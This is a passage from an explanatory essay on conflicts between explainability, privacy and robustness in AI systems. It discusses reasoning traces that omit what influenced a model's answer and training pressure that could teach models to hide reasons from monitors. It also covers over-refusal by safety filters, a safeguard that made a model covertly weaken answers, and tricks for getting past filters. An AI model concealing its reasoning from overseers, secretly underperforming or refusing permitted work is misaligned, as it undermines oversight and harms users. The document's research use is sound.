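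An attribution can look clear and still be wrong. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether the highlighted pixels contained the information needed to classify a picture. They mostly did for adversarially trained models, but often didn't for ordinary ones.

The bank would probably gain less from this than a hospital that analyses X-rays, because people can already interpret income and debt more easily than single pixels. It would also have to check the effect on past borrowers' privacy, since the defences that Song and colleagues tested made membership inference easier. Still, these findings suggest that developers don't always have to choose between a secure model and an explainable one.

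### Protecting people and protecting property

If a competitor copies the bank's model, the bank loses some of the advantage it paid for, but the copying itself doesn't harm applicants or past borrowers. If fraudsters learn how to get past the fraud detector, customers can lose their savings. Both are security failures in the usual sense, but only the second causes the kind of harm that robustness is meant to prevent under the European Guidelines. The bank's property matters too, and the law protects some of it as trade secrets. But a company that wants to protect its investment should say so rather than present this as concern for its customers.

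A fraudster might copy a bank's loan model and practise on the copy. Oksuz and colleagues note that a copy can also help an attacker infer things about the people in the training data. The bank then has reason to withhold explanations to protect people as well as property, provided it can show that such an attack is realistic and that explanations would make it much easier.

The two kinds of reason also call for different measures. To protect its investment, the bank can limit the number of explanations, round the figures in them and forbid auditors to pass on what they see. An applicant can still find out why the bank refused the loan. To protect its customers, the bank may have to hide some rules completely, such as those it uses to detect forged payslips. Honest applicants lose little, because knowing these rules wouldn't help them improve their finances.

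NarxCare's developer keeps its proprietary formula secret, but a list of the prescriptions that raised one patient's score would reveal very little of it to a competitor. Someone who lies to get opioids might learn from the list that visits to several pharmacies count toward the score, but the Florida Department of Health already tells patients that.

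## Reasoning traces of language models

So far, the bank has had to compute its explanations separately. Language models read and write text, and many write a *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, the trace might seem to make a separate explanation unnecessary. For the refused applicant, it might compare the debt of €12,000 with the income of €30,000, discuss the two missed payments, and end with a refusal.

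An applicant could follow a model's reasoning trace more easily than a list of scores. But the trace may contain details about anyone whose file the model has read, and a competitor could use it to train a rival model. The better the trace explains the decision, the more the applicant loses if the bank hides the trace.

### Whether the trace explains the answer

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. The trace therefore affects the answer, but so does the prompt, and some of the prompt's influence can bypass the trace. If an applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to refuse, the trace may still mention only the applicant's debt.

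Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how often reasoning traces omit something that influenced the model's answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model then switched to A, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares giving the model a hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam.

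The traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that both rates were lower on harder questions, by a relative 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose developers had published their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The share of traces that acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on model family and training method than on model size. The share also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% when the user suggested an answer. If the same rate applied when a loan officer wrote "I would refuse this one" in an applicant's file, the trace would omit the note's influence in nearly half of the cases where it changed the decision.

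These rates depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. In 2026, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the hint test on thirty models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that the project couldn't reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. The rate was close to the published one when an older Claude model judged the traces, but a newer Claude model judged the same traces to be much more faithful, and nobody knows which judge was right.

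The project also found that all thirty models still followed some of the hints, contradicting Anthropic's statements that such tests no longer worked because newer models hardly used them. Traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A bank that studied only its model's mistakes might therefore overestimate how much the traces reveal about the model's other decisions.

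*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues for a less demanding sense of *faithfulness*, in which a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for answer A, and the trace might accurately report the argument that decided the model's answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. But if an applicant's postcode led the model to look for reasons to refuse them, the applicant needs to know that, even if the debt it found was real.

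### Personal details in traces

An incomplete explanation can still reveal a lot about people. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models as personal assistants. Each prompt contained an invented person's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one detail from the profile. The right answer depended on the setting, as in the contextual integrity view of privacy. For example, a doctor needs to know someone's age, but a restaurant doesn't.

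The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their traces instead of real details. The eight models trained to reason in this way mostly did not follow the instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail. Placeholders appeared in 5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and in about 1% or less of the other models' traces.

Green and colleagues found that when personal details appeared in traces, about three quarters of the cases were simple recall. For example, a model asked whether to share someone's age would first write down the age. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

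Longer reasoning made the answers more private but the traces less private. The researchers forced three models to extend their traces from 175 to 1,050 word fragments. The privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average, while the share of traces containing a private detail rose by about 12 points. Two of the models also became noticeably less likely to share details that the task required, while the third changed little.

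A bank can't rely on these details staying in the trace. On average, the models accidentally included some of their reasoning in 5.5% of answers. The researchers also asked the models to repeat any text in their context that began as traces often do, with a word such as "Okay". In about a quarter of cases, this revealed a private detail that a similar attack on the prompt had not revealed.

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) studied a situation closer to the bank's by simulating assistants for organisations such as a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. Each assistant had invented records for three people and an instruction to give each person only their own data. One of the three then asked for information about another.

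In the four model families that could write traces, between 3% and 49% of replies revealed protected information only in the trace. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked something in the answer or the trace. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Hiding the trace doesn't always protect privacy, because reasoning can change what an answer reveals. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, a larger Qwen3 model refused to answer for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't. Its refusals revealed information because it had looked up the diagnosis before refusing. If half of the people in question have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a particular person has one from 50% to 75%.

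Traces can also expose people whose data developers used to train the model. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) found that traces tend to be confident and resemble recall when the prompt contains a text from the training data, but uncertain and formulaic when it doesn't. An attack based on this difference was up to 23.8% more accurate than earlier membership inference attacks.

Developers can try to filter personal details out of traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters, including fixed rules and language models acting as judges. One filter caught the most details and another best protected the most sensitive ones, but both performed poorly on some models.

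Green and colleagues replaced private details in the trace before the model wrote its answer. This improved the privacy of the answers by about 3 percentage points on average, but lowered the models' success at sharing the right details by about 8 points. A bank could avoid much of that loss by removing details only from the copy that people see, although the original would still be at risk while the bank stored it. The bank could protect past borrowers better by never giving the model their files when it assesses someone else.

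### What developers show, and why

The main developers no longer show users full traces. OpenAI shows summaries instead, both in ChatGPT and to programmers who build on its models, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025). Programmers get these summaries only on request, according to OpenAI's current guide. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, programmers who don't request a summary get an empty field. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the model's reasoning and an optional summary, which may be empty.

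Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, returned its full trace. For the next generation, *Extended thinking*, documentation from Amazon Web Services, told customers who wanted full traces to contact their account team. This was a form of tiered access, although it depended on a commercial relationship rather than on who needed an explanation.

The companies give several reasons for hiding traces. OpenAI explains in its *Model Spec* (2025) that a trace may include "unaligned content", such as reasoning about answers that would violate its rules. It also cites "competitive reasons".

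Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so OpenAI can't hide their traces. It recommends that organisations use the full traces for analysis and safety research but not show them to end users. One reason is that a trace can reveal the organisation's instructions to the model. At the bank, those instructions might include its rules for detecting forged payslips.

Anthropic's main stated concern is *distillation*, which is copying a model by training another model on its output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that people run distillation campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This gives Anthropic a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, but the public has little evidence to judge how much of the secrecy each reason justifies.

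Anthropic acknowledges that traces "can contain private information", and on some newer models only the account that created an encrypted trace, or a linked account, can use it. This restriction protects people when someone shares or leaks a conversation. Privacy is a reason to keep traces from outsiders, but it doesn't explain why users can't read traces about their own data.

### The pressure to make traces presentable

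A refused loan applicant would benefit from seeing everything that influenced the decision, while past borrowers want the bank to leave out their details. Developers want to keep the model's reasoning trace from competitors. Their safety staff also monitor traces for signs of deception and other unwanted behaviour, which works only if those signs appear in the traces.

A company that shows full traces has a reason to train its models to write presentable ones. It could reward traces that contain no offensive remarks, personal details or embarrassing reasons. A model that assesses applicants might then stop using their postcodes, or it might keep using them and stop mentioning them. A grader who reads only the trace can't tell which happened and rewards both equally.

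In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this had made the traces less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading of this kind would make traces less revealing, and it still aims to avoid it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

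Hiding traces reduces this pressure, because a company has less reason to polish text that customers never see. This argument for secrecy doesn't depend on protecting the company's investment. But hiding traces helps only if the company leaves them alone, and customers can't check this themselves.

Training a model to keep personal details out of its traces might protect people better than instructing it to do so, and a trace that refers to "another borrower" can be as honest as one that gives a name. But if the reward also discourages the model from mentioning that it relied on the other borrower's file, the trace becomes more private by becoming less truthful. To test for this, the bank would have to change the other borrower's file and check whether the decision changes.

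### Summaries as a compromise

A summary of the reasoning trace gives users something to read without giving competitors the full text. It can also leave out harmful content. OpenAI says it uses a second model to review what users see and block harmful content. Because the summary is a separate text, the company can make it presentable without training the original model to write differently.

Summaries protect personal details less reliably. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, so an accurate summary might mention a past borrower's default if that was a key idea. The bank would therefore have to check summaries for personal details as carefully as it would check full traces.

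Summarizing a trace can also lose information. Suppose a loan officer's note influences many decisions, 60% of the traces in those cases mention it, and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions. Applicants who see only the summaries would then learn about the note in 48% of the cases. The real share could be much higher or lower, and outsiders can't measure it because they can't compare Anthropic's or OpenAI's summaries with the hidden traces.

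Seeing only a model's answer could be worse than seeing a summary of its reasoning trace. Young searched for keywords that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers, so a good summary could include many acknowledgements that the answer leaves out. This is the strongest argument for summaries, but the study doesn't show how much other models' summaries retain, because Young used models whose full traces were available.

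Providing only summaries of reasoning traces also limits what researchers can check. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* had to judge the faithfulness of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models from summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints, but their summaries rarely showed it. The models may not have written about the hints in their reasoning, or the summariser may have left them out.

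Users can learn from the documentation that they are reading a summary, but they may not think to look. In June 2026, the blogger 0o_MrPatrick_o0 described opening the saved logs of Anthropic's coding tool to read the model's reasoning (*Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*). The logs contained an encrypted signature and no text. The blogger read the documentation only after this, and learned that the tool displayed summaries. This is one person's experience, but a plain label beside the text would have prevented the misunderstanding.

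A label wouldn't show whether a particular summary is accurate. The user can't decrypt the trace, and Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reveal their reasoning in the answer. Customers pay for the full trace, including the parts they can't read. An independent auditor with access to both the traces and the summaries could check a sample for personal details and missing reasons, and the company could publish the error rates without publishing the traces.

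Even an accurate summary of the trace would be a poor basis for the bank's refusal letter, because the trace may omit what decided the case. The bank can get better evidence by running the application again with one change, such as a lower debt of €9,000 or a different postcode. It should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the lower debt consistently leads to approval and the postcode makes no difference, the bank can tell the applicant that the debt was too high.

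## When robustness measures work against harm prevention

The bank also has to keep its system working when people try to deceive it. The European Guidelines ask for robustness because failures hurt people, but robustness can also conflict with harm prevention. Developers have to choose particular measures, each of which guards against one threat and may cause some other kind of harm. Doctors have the same problem with drugs that prevent strokes but can cause bleeding.

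When a robustness measure causes harm, the harm often falls on people other than those it protects. A bank that hardens its lending system against forged applications protects its own money and the people whose identities fraudsters might use. But if the hardened system misjudges more honest applicants, more of them are wrongly refused loans.

### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, written θ, to make its average loss on the training records as small as possible. In adversarial training, they try to keep the loss small even if an opponent alters every record first:

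minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ; x′ᵢ, yᵢ), with each x′ᵢ within a distance r of xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is one of the n training records, yᵢ is the correct answer for it, and L is the loss. The maximum represents the opponent, who picks the altered record x′ᵢ that makes the loss largest. The limit r keeps alterations small enough that the correct answer should stay the same. For photographs, a common limit is a change of 8 out of 255 brightness steps per pixel.

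Developers usually can't find the worst alteration exactly. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, describe one of the most effective ways to approximate it:

1. Work out how the loss would change if each input value rose slightly.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Bring back any value that has moved further than r from where it started.
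4. Repeat these three steps several times.
5. Adjust the model so that it gives the original correct answer for the altered record.

The bank's developers would have to choose a separate limit for each input. Suppose the bank had no outside records of debt, so fraudsters could understate theirs by €3,000. If the developers allowed for changes of that size, they would push the system towards treating debts of €9,000 and €12,000 alike, since an applicant who reports €9,000 might owe €12,000. But an applicant who really owes €9,000 is a better risk. The system would have to ignore part of what honest applicants report, and would assess them less accurately as a result. A bank that checks debts against outside records can avoid this loss of accuracy.

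### Lower accuracy, wider gaps and more leakage

Song and colleagues measured several effects of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Their attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered new pictures classified correctly | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Altered new pictures classified correctly | 0% | 46.6% |
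| Correct guesses about whether a picture was in the training data | 57.4% | 75.7% |

The defence made the model much more accurate on altered pictures, but it also made it wrong about nearly 8 more of every 100 ordinary ones. Whether it reduces errors overall depends on what share of inputs attackers have altered. If all errors are equally bad, the two effects cancel out when that share is about 14%. If it is only 1%, an error on an altered input has to be more than 16 times as bad as an error on an ordinary one before the defence is worthwhile. That could well be true of a system that controls access to a bank vault, but it is much less obvious for one that sorts holiday photographs.

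Developers can choose a milder defence. When Song and colleagues trained the model to resist changes of only 2 steps per pixel, it classified 93.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. But this training did not cover larger changes, so developers would need a reason to think attackers would stay within the smaller limit.

The average can also hide who is most affected by the loss of accuracy. According to Cresswell, adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes, the categories a model has to tell apart. Researchers have traced this partly to some classes being inherently harder to recognise. For a lending model, the classes are people who will repay and people who won't. If adversarial training mostly reduced accuracy for people who will repay, the bank would turn away more creditworthy applicants, while its overall accuracy might hardly change. The bank should count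 wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately before and after adversarial training.

Helping a badly served group can also make a model less robust. Cresswell cites work by Tran and co-authors in which fairness measures moved the decision boundary closer to the training records on average, so smaller alterations could push an input across it.

Past borrowers face a different risk, since all six defences that Song and colleagues tested made membership inference easier. Three of them come with a method for proving that no alteration within the limit can change the model's answer for a given input, but such a proof doesn't protect privacy. On photographs of faces, the attacker's advantage over guessing rose to as much as 4.5 times its level without a defence, and the largest increases came from among these three.

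Developers want an adversarially trained model to resist alterations of any input, but they can only train it on the records they have. On CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 96% of altered training pictures but only 47% of altered new ones. An attacker who has someone's record can therefore alter it slightly and check whether the model still gives the right answer with high confidence. If it does, the record was probably in the training data. Song and colleagues also removed a few training pictures at a time and retrained the model. Its confidence about the missing pictures changed more than an ordinary model's did, so individual records had more influence on it.

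These figures assume that the attacker has found the best threshold. As with attacks that use explanations, most positive results outside the laboratory could still be false alarms. The attack also relies on the model's confidence in its answer, which the bank doesn't have to print in its letters.

The developers can also reduce the leakage without giving up the defence. In one experiment, Song and colleagues altered only half of the training pictures. The model still classified 43% of altered new pictures correctly, compared with 47% under the full defence, while correct guesses about whether a picture was used in training fell from 76% to 67%. Ordinary accuracy was about the same. If this held for loan applications, the bank could keep most of the protection against fraudsters and roughly halve the extra risk to past borrowers, but it would have to decide whose records to alter.

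### What newer research has changed

Adversarial training still had these side effects in 2025, when Cresswell reviewed them. More recent work helps explain why accuracy falls. Binkyte and colleagues want models to ignore certain patterns, including shortcuts that hold in familiar data but fail elsewhere. Suppose loan applicants who came through a certain broker nearly always repaid because the broker turned risky customers away. A model that uses the broker's name will seem accurate until the broker stops screening people. A model that doesn't use it will be less accurate than the first on the old data, but more accurate once the screening stops.

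Binkyte and colleagues would therefore judge models by their accuracy across changed conditions, which they call interventional accuracy. By this measure, some of what a model appears to lose when it is made robust is only a shortcut. They also cite Richens and Everitt, who showed theoretically that an agent that can cope with many environments must have learned something about causes and effects.

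Relying on causes helps most when circumstances change without anyone trying to deceive the model. Fraudsters can also lie about real causes of repayment, such as income, and a model that relies only on causes will be misled unless the bank checks. Nor can every loss of accuracy be justified this way, since the adversarially trained model got ordinary pictures wrong that were of the kind it was supposed to recognise.

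### When private training weakens a defence

The bank may want both to protect past borrowers with differential privacy and to defend against fraudsters. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that the first aim can interfere with the second. They trained two types of network, each with and without privacy noise, to recognise handwritten digits, then measured how often small alterations to the images could fool them.

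The noise in private training is proportional to the cap on each record's influence. The table gives results for one of the networks. The formal privacy guarantee depends on the ratio of noise to cap, which was the same for all four private versions, so they were equally private.

| Training | Fooled by small alterations | Fooled by larger alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, cap of 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
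| Private, cap of 3 | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| Private, cap of 5 | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| Private, cap of 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% |

With a low cap, the private network was about as robust as the ordinary one, and somewhat more robust against larger alterations, but with a high cap attackers could fool it most of the time. A bank that carelessly chose the higher cap would therefore weaken its defences without benefiting borrowers. The effect was similar but smaller in the other network. Small alterations fooled it 27.5% of the time with ordinary training, 38.5% with a cap of 1 and 57.2% with a cap of 10.

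Boenisch and colleagues report an increase from 19% to 95% in the share of pictures that an attacker could alter to fool the network. Cresswell cites these figures but describes them as success rates of membership inference. If that were right, differential privacy would have made people in the training data much easier to identify, which is the opposite of its purpose. Correctly described, the figures still support Cresswell's point that private training can make a model less robust. But the 95% comes from one of three private networks that Boenisch and colleagues selected to demonstrate a particular fault, so it is weak evidence about private training in general.

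That fault is called *gradient masking*. Many attacks use the model's gradients to find the most damaging alteration, as adversarial training does. In the three selected networks, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so these attacks failed and the networks looked robust. Another attack, which used only the networks' outputs, fooled them easily. A bank that tested its private model with gradient attacks alone could conclude that privacy had made it safer and deploy it with hardly any protection.

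All of this comes from small networks and simple pictures, but it supports Cresswell's advice to test every property again after each change.

### Filters that turn away legitimate users

Some people try to get a language model's help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. Developers can train the model to refuse or put a filter in front of it, but either measure will also block some legitimate questions, a problem known as *over-refusal*.

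Anthropic accepted a substantial trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told. Unlike adversarial training, which changes the model for everyone, this kind of filter affects only people whose requests are flagged, though they may lose a lot.

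The published rates differ widely because they measure different things. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the results of two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

| What the rate covers | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index | About 8% |
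| Biology and cybersecurity questions put by Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The testers' figures are closer to a false-alarm rate because the testers had no harmful purpose, although some of their cybersecurity questions may have asked for what the filter should block. The average is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience, since a novelist might never notice the filter and a biologist could hardly use the model for work.

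Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Most tricks for getting past the filter move its boundary only a little, so people who use them reach harmless material first. If the filter blocked only dangerous requests, the same tricks would give access to something dangerous. A developer who removed all the false alarms would therefore make the filter easier to defeat.

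One addition to the filter had a weaker justification. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Yet every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker blocked by the classifier could have used one of those models instead. The best argument for the classifier may be that it helped end the suspension.

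Biology was the hardest area to filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, so a legitimate request can look just like a dangerous one. Anthropic thought a model this capable could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

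In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers remained largely shut out unless they qualified for special access. The improvement suggests that much of the original loss in answer quality came from an imprecise filter, and that Anthropic could reduce it without abandoning the protection. Patients and students had received weaker answers for the two months before the retraining.

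Another safeguard made Fable 5 deliberately weaken its answers, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After protests, the company made the restriction visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. The low rate didn't justify hiding the restriction, because users who don't know they got a bad answer may rely on it, whereas a refusal would let them look for help elsewhere.

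The safeguards also reduced privacy. Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. A bank using such a model to assess loan applications would still have had to let another company store its applicants' details for 30 days.

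### Removing dangerous material from training

A filter works only while the developer controls access to the model. The Chinese company Moonshot lets people download its Kimi models and run them on their own computers, where they could switch any filter off. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot therefore tried to make the model itself less able to hack.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit the model's ability to attack computers. Nobody had set out to teach the model this ability, but it had picked it up from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The company then gave the model recently discovered flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and tested whether the model could use them to take control.

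A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing this material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. General programming skill apparently contributes a lot to hacking ability.

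One clear advantage of removal over a filter is that it doesn't turn anyone away. A student who asks how a famous computer virus worked still gets an answer. But the loss of ability affects defenders as much as attackers, because both need to find flaws. Maier reports Moonshot's own argument that open models help people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. Some of those people will now miss flaws that the other version would have found.

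It is harder to say how much harm Moonshot prevented. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same tasks. An attacker who found 81% too low could download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot gave a more modest reason for its decision, saying it didn't want freely available models to push hacking ability beyond what the best closed models already offered. The decision may still do some good if other developers follow it. Moonshot also had more reason than Anthropic to be cautious in advance, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could loosen its filter after two months.

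### When 5,000 wrong refusals are worth it

Suppose a language model's filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of a million harmless requests, or 5,000, and correctly blocks 90 of 100 harmful ones. It then blocks about 56 harmless requests for each harmful one. A smoke alarm with the same record might still be well worth having.

To justify the filter, the developer has to know what those 90 requests would have led to. Some of the people who made them would have given up, failed, or got the same help from another model. If one in ten would have caused harm they couldn't have caused otherwise, the filter prevented nine harmful acts. Those acts would have to be, on average, at least 556 times as bad as a wrong refusal for the filter to do more good than harm. If only one in a hundred would have caused such harm, each act would have to be about 5,556 times as bad.

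Both conditions could easily hold if the harmful acts are attacks on hospitals and the wrong refusals delay people by a few minutes, but probably not if the harmful acts are rude limericks. For the worst dangers, the developer can't estimate the benefit from the number of blocked requests. A filter that reduces the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by one in 100,000 saves one life on average, while a reduction of one in ten million saves a hundredth of a life. Such attacks are so rare that the two filters could have identical records for years.

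The 5,000 refusals also differ in seriousness. One might stop a pupil from finishing homework, and another might stop a nurse from finding out quickly whether a patient has taken a dangerous dose. It also matters whether 5,000 people each lose one answer or 50 toxicologists each lose 100. In the second case, a small group can't do its work, for the sake of a protection that everyone shares. Even a developer who knew all of this would have to compare lost research with lives, and there may be no common scale for the two.

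Showing that a filter is better than no filter doesn't show how strict it should be. Suppose a milder version would wrongly block 1,000 harmless requests and catch 85 of the 100 harmful ones. The stricter version catches five more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 800 for each additional harmful request caught. Its overall average of 56 wrong refusals per harmful request caught doesn't show this. The developer might reasonably accept the rate of 800 if the five extra requests concerned biological weapons, but not if they concerned stolen passwords for a video service.

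The developer can also make each wrong refusal less harmful. If a weaker model answers the blocked requests, and nine out of ten users with harmless requests find its answer good enough, 500 people lose something important instead of 5,000. A quick human review could help many of those 500. These steps don't let more harmful requests succeed, as long as the weaker model can't give attackers the help they want and the reviewers aren't easily fooled.

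## Who may decide, and what the law requires

Anthropic and Moonshot decided for themselves how much usefulness to give up for safety. A bank in the European Union has less freedom when it refuses a loan, because the law entitles the applicant to some explanation and the bank doesn't make the final decision about what it may withhold.

### The right to meaningful information

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must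 at least let the person give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

People need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it properly, so Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Recital 63, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but a company should not use this as a reason to refuse all information. The bank must therefore give applicants some information but need not reveal everything, and the GDPR doesn't specify how much is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

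### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, whom the Court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that CK couldn't afford it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret. In October 2019, a federal court found that the company had broken the law, either by not explaining the score or at least by not giving enough reasons why it couldn't. The company had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It disclosed nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, decided that CK already knew enough.

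CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit, while the assessment that lost her the contract showed the opposite. But disclosing those scores might have exposed other people's data. The Vienna court therefore had to deal with both a trade secret and other people's privacy, and it asked the Court of Justice what to do.

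### What the company must explain

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if its system is complicated.

Providing a formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because most people could understand neither. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, which would show how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it left the national court to judge whether this is sufficient in a given case. The bank's applicant could likewise learn that a debt of €9,000 would have been low enough.

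The law requires short, plain explanations. These also tend to reveal the least about past borrowers, which reduces the conflict between explicability and privacy.

Because the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", a bank could break this rule by taking its explanations from a second, more private model, or by copying its reasons from an incomplete reasoning trace. If the Vienna court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK differed from the one that counted against her, the company would have to explain why.

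### Who weighs the objection

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so they can examine a formula without publishing it. A court can allow full or partial disclosure, and wherever possible should choose a form that doesn't infringe anyone's rights.

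Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court rejected this rule because EU law requires someone to weigh the interests case by case, and a member state can't fix the result in advance. The Court's position is close to that of writers such as Whittlestone and colleagues, who want to settle conflicts in context. But the Court also took the weighing away from the company, which partly answers critics who ask who decides how much each interest counts.

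The bank will rarely have much to submit, because naming debt and missed payments as the main factors reveals no real trade secret and identifies no borrower. In the harder case, where the system refused one fisherman mainly because another had defaulted, the bank would have to show the authority or a court what it wanted to hide. The applicant might then learn that the system had relied on very few similar cases, but not whose they were.

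The judgment leaves practical problems. CK had won in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what she was entitled to know about a contract for €10 a month. A bank that refuses 10,000 people a year can't send each file to an authority and expect a timely answer. It would make more sense for the authority to examine one type of letter and the reasons for what it omits, and review individual files only in unusual cases like the fisherman's.

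### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had extended what counts as such a decision to include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. An applicant may still fall outside the rule if a loan officer actually makes the decision and the score is only one consideration.

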